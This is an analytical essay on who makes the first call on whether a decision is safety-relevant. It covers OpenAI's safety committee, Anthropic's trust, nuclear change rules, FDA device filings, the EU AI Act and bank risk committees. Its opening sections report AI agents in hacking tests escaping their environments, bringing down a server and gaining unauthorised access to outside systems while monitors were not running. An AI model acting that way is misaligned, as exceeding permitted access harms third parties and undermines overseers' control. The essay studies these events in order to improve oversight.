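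The staff's advice on 27 June was in effect the first judgment about whether this was a safety decision. They treated the activity as a problem that engineers could manage while the tests continued. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked if the SSC should see it, or whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. The first role OpenAI has announced for the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

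The memorandum's wording was probably broad enough to cover the incident, since testing an unreleased model is part of "model development" and a break-in is clearly a security matter. But paragraph 9 refers to "processes and practices", and a committee that reviews those might not see each use of them. Its members could approve a rule requiring monitoring for every risky test and never learn that a particular test had none. OpenAI later acknowledged that its automated monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

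OpenAI called the incident a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI. In August, it announced new safeguards, slowed some of its training and said it would update the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The messages in May look more alarming in hindsight than they may have at the time. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and the agents had brought down a server.

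The critics rate OpenAI's compliance with paragraph 8 as "potentially noncompliant", partly because of this incident. The evidence so far does not establish a breach, because a director who considers only the mission can still make a terrible mistake. To show a breach, an investigator would need to find that directors had considered the tests and had let money influence their decision. No public evidence shows that any director considered the tests before the attack. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and could obtain the internal records that would answer this.

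### The Pentagon contract and the dismissals

OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, after holding an all-staff meeting that day. President Trump had ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts only hours before the deal, according to a Fortune headline that Not For Private Gain cites. The critics did not know whether the SSC had reviewed the contract or contributed to it, and they asked OpenAI to disclose this. OpenAI had not publicly answered by September.

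If the Pentagon was buying a model that the committee had already reviewed, OpenAI could reasonably argue for leaving the committee out. The committee could reasonably reply that military use is a new deployment with new risks. The contract that defines the approval right is unpublished, so neither argument can be checked against it. The committee's part-time members would also have had a few hours to study a deal that executives wanted to sign, unless OpenAI had consulted them earlier in the negotiations.

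The two sides in the October dismissals disagreed openly about whether the firings were a safety matter. The researchers have a stronger case that they were than most employees would, because two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI had promised the SSC would oversee. Removing investigators can affect an investigation even if managers do it for an unrelated reason.

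OpenAI could answer that a company must be able to enforce confidentiality on its safety teams too. If every dismissal of a safety researcher needed the committee's approval, the committee would have to handle routine personnel matters. Paragraph 9 also fits dismissals badly, since firing somebody is not obviously a process for developing or deploying models. A narrower rule would avoid much of the problem by requiring the committee's consent only for dismissing someone who is working on an investigation it oversees.

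The public doesn't know whether the committee's members heard about the dismissals beforehand, or what they did about the researchers' letter to them. If the PBC's directors took part in the decision, outsiders don't know whether they thought paragraph 8 applied. The outcome may depend on how the committee interprets its own oversight of the investigation. If the committee had demanded to review the dismissals, the circular part of paragraph 8 would have made that demand a safety issue, and the directors would have had to answer it without regard to the stockholders.

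In November, OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its safety work from inside. One was METR, the evaluator central to Korbak's account of his firing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for talking to employees and resolving disputes. OpenAI has published no comparable procedure for disputes about the SSC's scope.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it decided being a public benefit corporation was not enough. That status lets directors balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, but it does not determine who the directors are. Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares and gave them to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

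These Class T shares pay nothing, and their main power is to elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first fill one of five board seats, then two and later three. The trust can now generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

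A company may have to choose between releasing a model this week and testing it for another month. At OpenAI, whether this counts as a safety decision determines if it needs the SSC's approval and if the directors may consider lost revenue. At Anthropic, the same directors decide under the same duty whatever anyone calls the decision, so an executive gains nothing at board level by describing it as a product launch. The trustees also have less need to hear about the release in time, since their influence comes from having already chosen the directors.

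That duty is weaker than OpenAI's on safety matters. Even when a decision is about a dangerous model, Anthropic's directors, including the trust's nominees, must weigh safety against other interests and are not required to put it first. The trust's powers also work slowly. It can replace directors who have made a bad choice, and Anthropic says the trust advises the board and the company's leaders, but electing directors does not let it stop a particular release the way the SSC can.

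AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. It also described a paper that nonetheless preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, but accepted that neither had removed the tension between profit and mission.

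According to the October filing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share once the public offering is complete. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so outside investors could not win an ordinary stockholder vote without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also doubts that the trustees are the right people for the job, and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

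Anthropic sorts decisions by the type of vote. The trust elects most of the directors, the founders control the general stockholder votes, and employees will have a class of shares that lets them vote on a limited set of matters. People are less likely to argue about these boundaries than about the meaning of "safety", because a vote to elect a director is easy to recognise. The founders' control protects the company from investors who want faster profits, but not from founders who want to move faster than the trust's directors do.

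Lévesque (2026) is sceptical of both designs. *Public Good or Private Gain?* argues that AI companies need so much capital that they end up resolving every conflict in favour of financial interests, whatever their structure. Kolter testified that the SSC did delay models, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. But two formal requests for delays of unknown length are modest evidence, and the point about capital also applies to Anthropic's board, because even directors chosen by the trust have to pay for the next generation of models. OpenAI's terms may come under the same pressure. Fortune quoted one observer who would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify them so it could go public at a good price.

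### The judgement inside Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves open part of the question of who decides what counts as a safety decision. The policy links stricter safeguards to evidence that a model has become more dangerous, so somebody must judge when a model has reached that point. A test score rarely settles this, because staff choose which tests to run and how hard to push the model to show what it can do, and then have to interpret mixed results. An executive who wants a quick release can get one by concluding that the model falls short of the threshold, without claiming that the release is a business decision.

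In the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024, two managers, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", made the initial judgement. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

The policy argues against pausing alone, so a second judgement concerns other companies. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Somebody must therefore assess what rivals are doing as well as what Anthropic's own model can do. Executives know a good deal about their competitors, but they also have the most to gain from concluding that rivals will not stop.

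Some failures happen before anyone makes either judgement. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Not For Private Gain considers these incidents less serious than OpenAI's and attributes them to a misconfiguration by an outside vendor. Directors, whoever elects them, do not check the settings of individual tests. They depend on an employee to notice a problem and decide it is serious enough to report.

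## Who should make the first call on a new decision?

The employee who must notice a safety problem usually works on the project that a referral would delay. Organisations leave the first call to project staff, who hear about a decision before anyone else and understand it best. A committee that made every first call would have to read every proposal, which at a nuclear reactor means hundreds a year. Project staff therefore often decide in practice what counts as a safety decision, even where a committee has the formal authority.

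The drawback of having the project team make the first call is that it wants the project to go ahead. Its members may also have got used to describing dangers in milder terms, as staff at General Motors and NASA did before people died. Even an honest and alert team may refer too few decisions, because it bears all the consequences of a delay but only some of the consequences of an accident.

### What a referral is worth

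A small model shows how large this effect can be. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real company. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a new decision is safety-relevant, meaning that it will cause a loss *L* if it goes ahead without review. A review prevents a share *r* of that loss. The delay costs *c*, whether or not the review finds anything. On average, a referral prevents a loss of *q* × *r* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

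$$q > \frac{c}{rL}$$

If *r* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. The organisation should refer any decision with more than a 4% chance of being safety-relevant.

If a business unit makes the first call, it bears the whole delay but only a fifth of the loss, because the rest falls on other departments, customers or the public. To the unit, reviewing a safety-relevant decision saves 10 instead of 50, so it refers a decision only when the chance that it is safety-relevant is above 2/10, or 20%. If that chance is 10%, a referral would prevent an expected loss of 5, and the delay would count as a loss of 2. But the unit counts only 1 of the 5, so it doesn't refer the decision.

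A safety body has the opposite bias. If it feels the whole loss but only a quarter of the delay, it will claim any decision with more than a 0.5/50, or 1%, chance of being safety-relevant. That includes a decision with a 2% chance, where a review prevents an expected loss of 1 but the delay loses the organisation 2.

| Who makes the first call | Saving from review of a safety-relevant decision | Cost of delay | Refers above |
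|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs all costs | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Business unit | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Safety body | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Business unit facing an expected penalty of 40 | 10 + 40 | 2 | 4% |

The last row shows one remedy. If the unit expects a penalty of 40 whenever it wrongly labels a decision "not safety", it stands to lose 50 instead of 10. Its threshold returns to 4%, since 2/(10 + 40) = 0.04.

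An expected penalty has to allow for mistakes that nobody discovers. If the company catches one wrong call in ten, it must charge 400 for each one it catches, which is four times the loss from the accident. Few companies would charge a product team that much, so catching more mistakes would work better.

A quicker review also helps. If the committee offered a preliminary review that cost the unit 0.4 instead of 2, the unit would refer every decision above 0.4/10, or 4%, without any penalty. The ideal threshold would also fall, to 0.8%, so the unit would still refer too few decisions. But it would refer every decision that the penalty would have made it refer.

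The model treats *q* as known. In practice nobody knows it, and the unit that estimates it can convince itself that the number is low. The model also treats the quality of review as fixed, although an overloaded committee does worse work. If extra referrals halved *r*, the right threshold would double to 8%. Staff who fear a penalty may add to the overload by referring everything, or they may stop putting their doubts in writing.

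Assessing decisions one at a time also misses small risks that add up. Ten related changes, each with a 3% chance of being safety-relevant, would each fall below the 4% threshold, but a single review of all ten, at a cost of 2, could prevent an expected loss of 15.

### How nuclear operators classify their own changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor partly on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Operators keep changing their plants for decades afterwards. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator decides whether each change needs the NRC's prior approval through a licence amendment. The rule also covers changes to procedures, as well as tests that the safety report does not describe.

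Under the rule's current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change needs an amendment if it meets any of eight criteria. The first four cover "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction, the consequences of an accident, and the consequences of a malfunction. The fifth is the possibility of a new type of accident, and the sixth is a malfunction with a new result. The seventh covers changes that exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The eighth covers departures from the methods of analysis in the safety report.

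The operator's staff first check whether the rule applies to a change, then screen the change by asking whether it could interfere with how safety equipment is supposed to work. They write a full evaluation against the eight criteria only if the answer is yes. The operator must keep records of its reasons and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

Very few changes reach the regulator. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) cites NRC estimates that operators conduct about 475 screenings per reactor each year, which lead to about five evaluations. Nationwide, that came to about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. Operators requested about one amendment per site every ten years because of the 10 CFR 50.59 criteria alone.

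These figures do not prove that operators refer too few changes. Most changes at a power station are probably as minor as they look. Before the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, the industry complained that it had to seek amendments for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and that operators had abandoned some beneficial changes to avoid the process. A threshold that is too low can therefore delay safety improvements as well as other changes.

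The 1999 version introduced the phrase "more than a minimal increase". Operators compare each new change with a safety report that already includes their earlier changes, so several minimal increases could add up to a large one. The main guidance comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, and the NRC has endorsed it. But inspectors told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the guidance did not clearly define the phrase. One inspector with more than ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The NRC staff responsible for the process had not heard about these difficulties and called the guidance the best in existence.

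### How much the inspectors see

NRC inspectors visit each plant every three years to check these decisions, and inspectors based at the plants also review some modifications each year. For the three-yearly visit, the NRC suggests reviewing 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screenings or similar determinations. A plant with one reactor would produce about 15 evaluations and 1,425 screenings in three years. Inspectors might read most of the evaluations but less than 2% of the screenings, even though nearly all changes go no further than screening.

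If a wrong screening had a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty in the model would have to be 2,000, or twenty times the loss, to restore the right threshold. The real chance of discovery is higher for important changes because inspectors choose a "smart" sample, weighted towards the greatest risks. That is a sensible use of their time, but nobody can work out an overall error rate from what they find. The 2016 audit did not estimate one either.

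Inspectors have found individual mistakes. An archive kept by TRTR, an association of research reactors, lists a 2024 violation at the University of Utah, which had used 50.59 to make a change that required new technical specifications. Technical specifications are operating limits in the licence, and changing them always requires an amendment. In another case, the NRC found that Holtec, which makes casks for storing nuclear fuel, had changed a method of analysis without the amendment required by a similar rule. These two cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

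The two-yearly summaries could give the NRC a wider view than its samples, but for years hardly anyone there used them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined how NRC project managers had handled 21 recent updates to safety reports. The managers were supposed to take the operators' self-approved changes into account, but only two of their reviews mentioned those changes. One manager thought another group at headquarters read the summaries, and a second thought regional inspectors used them. In October 2016 the NRC stopped reviewing the summaries because it considered inspections enough.

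### The San Onofre steam generators

That 2014 inquiry concerned the best-documented dispute over a first call under the rule. Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, on the California coast. In 2006 it told the NRC that it would replace their four steam generators under 50.59. Steam generators are huge heat exchangers whose tubes also help keep radioactive steam inside the plant. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed about 24 tons more than the old one. Edison screened and evaluated the change and concluded that it needed no license amendment. In 2009 an NRC team inspected the paperwork for one reactor, one of 35 items it had chosen to examine, and agreed with Edison.

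In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked, less than a year after Edison finished installing it. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. In June 2013, Edison announced that it would permanently close both reactors. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* attributed the decision to the faulty generators.

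NRC specialists then reviewed Edison's paperwork and found conclusions without enough support, as well as changes of method that Edison should have considered for screening but had not listed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office said that Edison should have sought an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

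The NRC's own staff disagreed. In October 2015, their *Revised Director’s Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* found Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule. It also found that Edison had committed one minor violation by not properly justifying a change in its method for calculating stress. The staff argued that 50.59 had no bearing on the leak, because the cause was a design error that nobody had recognised and the rule is not a process for checking designs.

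The staff's verdict is less firm than it sounds. In the same document, the staff accepted that Edison's paperwork had gaps and concluded that further work to settle "conclusively" whether they mattered was not warranted. By then the reactors had closed. Edison's choice was also ordinary for the industry. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and six had done so after an amendment.

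If the staff were right and Edison followed the rule, the case exposes a weakness that penalties cannot fix. Edison's engineers gave the change a low chance of causing harm because they had not seen the flaw in their design. They had good reason to care, since the company went on to lose two reactors. A team that wrongly believes its AI agents cannot reach the internet will likewise see no need to refer a test of them for review. Only someone who checks such beliefs independently can correct the first call, and according to the former official, a full NRC review would have done so in Edison's case.

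### A proposal to trust operators further

The NRC now wants to give operators more freedom. In July 2026 it published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would change 50.59 in two ways. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change brings no more than a minimal increase in accidents or malfunctions. They could also make some changes to methods of analysis without prior approval if they had an acceptable programme for testing their models.

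The NRC argues for the second change on the grounds that an operator may currently need an amendment simply because it has adopted a better analytical tool, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Under the change, the NRC would review how an operator tests its models instead of reviewing each model. It aimed to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described that rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the same presidential order.

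Numbers should reduce the confusion over "minimal", as numerical triggers do elsewhere. But the operator's own model would produce them, so they would leave out any danger the model leaves out. The second change calls for particular caution because Edison's one confirmed violation of 50.59, at San Onofre, concerned a change of method. The reform might still improve safety overall if better tools reveal dangers that the old ones missed.

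### Letters that stay in the manufacturer's files

Medical device companies also make the first call themselves, using the FDA's test for significant changes. A change that meets the test needs a new filing, called a 510(k). For any other change, the company writes a "letter to file", which Innolitics, a firm that advises device makers, describes as a record of how the company concluded that no new filing was needed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the record should let an FDA investigator or another outsider follow the company's reasoning.

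The letter stays with the manufacturer. A nuclear operator must at least send its regulator a summary, but the FDA may learn of a wrong decision only when an investigator opens the file or the changed device causes problems. The FDA therefore can't use these letters to count decisions not to file, and it would need that count to calculate how often companies get them wrong.

The FDA has struggled even to change its advice on these calls. In 2011 it tried to replace its 1997 guidance. The law firm Sidley (2017) recounts that device makers objected that the new version would increase the number of filings exponentially, and that in 2012 Congress passed a law withdrawing the new version and telling the agency to report back. The FDA did not finish its replacement until 2017.

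If the companies' forecast was right, their objection was reasonable, because extra filings would have delayed some harmless changes and left reviewers with less time for dangerous ones. But the companies also made the first calls, and they had persuaded Congress to stop the regulator from changing how they made those calls. Executives at an AI company could similarly ask the board to block a safety committee's stricter guidance.

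### When AI providers exempt themselves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets companies classify some of their own AI products. It lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding who can borrow money. Companies that provide these systems must meet requirements that include risk management and human oversight. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider judges whether its system qualifies.

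To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that one of the listed uses involves.

A program that puts job applications into a standard format could be exempt, but one that scores applicants on their personal histories could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

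Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. An authority that disagrees can require the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. This is a weaker deterrent than the penalty in the model, because a provider that benefited from a mistake but didn't intend to avoid the rules can usually correct it without a fine.

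Registration partly offsets that weakness by giving authorities a list of exempted systems to check. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing registration for these systems and postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal that appears to keep registration and that moves the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, authorities will have little evidence before 2028 of how often providers wrongly exempt themselves.

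### Checking the calls that nobody referred

American nuclear regulation, FDA rules and the AI Act all let the organisation that wants to proceed make the first call. An AI company could do the same with its project teams, provided that somebody else looks at the decisions they classify as "not safety". The easiest step is to copy the nuclear rule and require a written reason for every significant call of this kind. The safety committee should be able to read these reasons without asking the team's permission.

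A second signature would help catch dangers that a team has missed. The person who signs should not share the project's deadline, and should answer to the committee. San Onofre's internal oversight board reviewed evaluations but reported to the plant's management. At an AI company, a colleague from another team who spends an hour questioning whether a test environment is really sealed may help more than a larger penalty.

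The committee could also re-examine a random sample of calls, which the NRC's inspectors do not do. If its staff checked 100 calls and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 3%. A company that makes 1,000 such calls a year could still be making nearly 30 mistakes, one of which might be disastrous. The committee would therefore also need to review calls that look dangerous, and it would need reviewers who can spot errors the original team missed.

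## How do banks decide what the risk committee must see?

Large banks set numerical limits on the risks they may take, partly to remove some of the judgement from the initial decision about what to report. Staff are supposed to report a breach to people senior enough to act on it. But somebody still has to choose what the bank measures and how, and a change in the method can end a breach without any change in the bank's investments.

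### The committee and the chief risk officer

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to require risk committees on the boards of large banks. The resulting rules are part of Regulation YY, and eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* contains the version for banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets.

The committee approves the bank's risk-management policies and oversees how they work. It must have no other duties. It reports directly to the full board and must meet at least once a quarter. Its chair cannot have worked for the bank in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

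The committee depends on the chief risk officer, who oversees the setting of limits across the bank and checks that the business keeps to them. The officer must report "risk-management deficiencies and emerging risks" to the committee. The officer answers directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so they can take bad news to the directors without the chief executive's permission. The bank must also set the officer's pay so that it doesn't discourage an honest assessment.

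Regulation YY does not specify how large a breach must be, or how long it must last, before the committee hears of it, so banks set those thresholds in their own policies. In practice, the chief risk officer often decides what is serious enough to pass on.

For *Why do Bank Boards have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks. Asked whom they mainly dealt with, all 18 who answered named the chief risk officer. One thought a chief risk officer could not last long once senior directors began to doubt the officer's candour. The chairs also rated how often their committees disagreed with management about risk policy, and the average was 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum).

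The lack of conflict could mean that managers bring sensible proposals, or that the committee rarely sees the ones it would reject. The interviews can't show which, because the chairs were describing their own committees. The chairs also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which leaves less time for risks that no regulator has asked about.

### When is a product new?

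A limit catches only the risks that a bank already measures, so Regulation YY's rules on liquidity risk (the danger that a bank will be unable to pay what it owes on time) include a separate check for new products. Senior management must approve new products and business lines before the bank offers them. It must also evaluate the liquidity risk of each new business line and of any new product that "could have a significant effect" on the bank's liquidity.

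Someone must decide that a product is new before this test can be applied. Suppose a bank has long offered accounts to technology companies and now plans to let them withdraw any sum instantly through an app. A product manager could call this an improvement to an existing account. A risk officer could reply that large depositors will be able to withdraw their money much faster in a panic. The provision doesn't define a new product, so the bank's own policy has to, and the product manager will probably be the first to interpret that policy.

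Even if everyone agrees that the app is a new product, senior management approves it, not the risk committee. The chief risk officer might report the app to the committee as an emerging risk. The committee must also approve any material change to the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency, so it would see the app if managers thought the app required such a change. Management must review significant products at least once a year for liquidity risks it did not anticipate, which gives the bank a second chance to notice a product that escaped the first review.

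### Two sides of one profit-seeking company

The members of a bank's risk committee are directors of a company that exists to make money for its owners, although the committee resembles a mission-bound body in having a single subject and an independent chair. The committee and the traders serve the same owners and may disagree only about how much risk is good for those owners.

Shareholders often want a bank to take more risk than is good for the public. Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, explains that they keep the gains from successful bets, while the public bears part of the cost when a large bank fails. Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to push risk committees towards the public interest, but he argues that it has hardly used that power. It has not given the committees an explicit duty to keep the bank sound, linked their members' pay to that goal, or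 held members to account for knowingly tolerating breaches of risk limits. He thinks it could still do all of this, though he accepts that tougher rules might make directors harder to recruit and restrict the flow of information to them.

Banks are weak evidence of how a body bound to a mission would decide the questions that reach it. A bank's risk committee could approve a gamble that is good for shareholders and bad for everyone else without neglecting its duty to the company, but OpenAI's directors could not justify a dangerous release by its benefit to shareholders.

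Banks are better evidence about whether warnings reach the right people, and they should be a relatively easy case. A trader and a risk officer both work for a company with an interest in surviving, so they have more in common than a sales team and a committee that must ignore sales. Individual managers may still gain by hiding a risk until they have collected their bonuses. But if warnings fail to reach the right people in a bank, an organisation whose two bodies have conflicting duties should expect at least as much trouble passing them on.

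### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). That year, its chief investment office in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale.

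One of the bank's main measures of the danger was value-at-risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR at 95% confidence is the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one day in twenty:

$$P(\text{loss} > \text{VaR}) = 5\%$$

Nobody can observe this number directly, so banks estimate it with a model, usually from past prices and assumptions about how different investments move together. Suppose a model treats a portfolio's daily gains and losses as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $60 million. The VaR is 1.645 times that, or about $99 million, which would breach a limit of $80 million. If a new model puts the standard deviation at $30 million, the VaR falls to about $49 million and the portfolio is back within the limit, although the bank has not sold anything. The traders could then increase their positions by more than half without breaching the limit.

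JPMorgan made a change of this kind in January 2012, when it adopted a model that roughly halved the reported VaR of the Whale's portfolio. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, which drew on a Senate investigation, approval for changes in how the bank measured risk went up to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The matter therefore reached senior people, but as a decision about a model rather than about whether to keep such a large bet, which would have raised different questions.

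People disagree about why the bank changed the model. Demos, an advocacy group, claims JPMorgan rushed the new model into use to stop the old one's warnings. It adds that good practice is to run two models side by side for several months, and that JPMorgan did not. The bank's own task force blamed operational errors in the new model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*.

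These explanations are compatible. Errors could explain why the new number was too low, but not why the bank began to rely on it when the old model was showing a breach. Demos presents the motive as a fact, but the timing doesn't prove it. A bank may have good reasons to replace a model it thinks exaggerates risk. Even so, the bank would have been wise to keep reporting the old number for a few months, which would have taken very little effort.

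The London office also broke limits other than VaR. Mother Jones reports that it broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, or nearly three times a day. The bank reported hundreds of breaches to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose officials later explained that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The senators' report criticised both the bank and the regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). When staff break limits several times a day, the breaches stop working as warnings, because people get used to them and can't easily pick out the one that matters.

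### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

The bank had two ways to measure its risk from changing interest rates. One estimated the effect on its interest income over the next year. The other, called economic value of equity, estimated the effect on the value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. The income measure showed that higher rates would help the bank, at least for a while, but the value measure showed that they would hurt it.

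In its statement of how much risk the bank should take, Silicon Valley Bank's full board measured interest-rate risk only by its effect on income, and tested that only against a gradual fall in rates. The bank also had limits on how much rate changes could reduce its economic value, and it broke them for years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the bank's failure. Reports of the breaches went to the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew.

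In this case, the initial decision and the referral were both correct. The risk committee received the warnings it was meant to receive, but the bank carried on. Wishnick writes that the committee tolerated the breaches and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising rates.

In April 2022, the bank ended a breach by changing its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. The value measure depends on this length of time, which nobody knows in advance. If customers leave money in low-interest accounts for years while market rates rise, the bank keeps borrowing at below-market rates, which offsets some of the loss on its securities. Assuming that deposits will stay longer therefore makes the bank look safer.

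Suppose a bank owns securities worth $100 and owes its depositors $90, so its equity is worth $10. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts the value of the securities by $4. If the bank treats its deposits like two-year debts, their value falls by about 2%, or $1.80, and its equity falls by $2.20, or 22%. If it treats them like three-year debts, their value falls by $2.70 and its equity falls by only $1.30, or 13%. A bank that limits this loss of equity to 15% could therefore get back within its limit by changing its assumption from two years to three.

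Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers called the change poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. Customers did move their money into accounts that paid interest, and the bank broke the limit again. In the meantime, it had removed the hedges that protected its income against higher rates, because it had become more worried about falling rates.

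Silicon Valley Bank treated its liquidity tests in a similar way. According to the Federal Reserve, from July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and it responded partly by adopting less cautious assumptions. One was that many customers would wait until after day 30 to withdraw their money. An analysis found that if they withdrew it sooner, up to $27 billion more might leave within the 30 days. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it that morning.

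Several people might have challenged the new assumptions. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month the bank changed its view of deposits, and the bank did not fill the post until December. Until then, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, did the job. The reviewers found that the bank's financial risk team collaborated with the business more than it challenged it. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on risk.

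The Federal Reserve's examiners also saw the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but mentioned the weaknesses only in informal comments. In January 2022 the bank discussed its new deposit assumption with them, and they recorded no concern. Examiners can issue formal findings, called "matters requiring attention", and the bank had 31 open when it failed. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had not ranked these findings by importance or focused them on the financial risks that caused the bank to fail. The bank already had so many warnings to work through that more referrals would not have helped.

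Since the failure, the Federal Reserve has not rewritten its rules on what a chief risk officer must send to the risk committee. The version of Regulation YY in force in July 2026 still dated from 2019, and its detailed rules on limits covered liquidity but not interest rates.

### Who may change the measure

At both banks, people on the side that wanted to take the risk could influence how the bank measured it. Once the bank has calculated a risk figure, it is hard to dispute whether that figure exceeds a numerical limit, so managers who want to avoid a breach have a strong reason to re-examine the calculation. They may do this sincerely. Models get more scrutiny when their results count against taking a risk, and a determined critic can find flaws in any complicated model.

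A bank could reduce the problem by requiring managers to refer to the committee any change in the risk measure that ends a breach or lowers a reported risk by more than, say, 10%. Managers would show the committee the old and new figures side by side for six months, and the old limit would apply until the committee agreed to the switch. The rule would delay some good models, and the committee would need somebody who understands the models and does not work for the traders. An AI company that uses test scores to decide which models go to its safety committee could adopt the same rule for changes to its tests.

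The rule alone would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because the committee there already knew about the breaches. For the rule to work, a bank would also need a committee willing to act and a risk officer with enough standing to insist.

### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the economists Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure whether that standing matters. They studied 72 listed American banking groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and scored each bank on six facts for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent member of the board's risk committee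 had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

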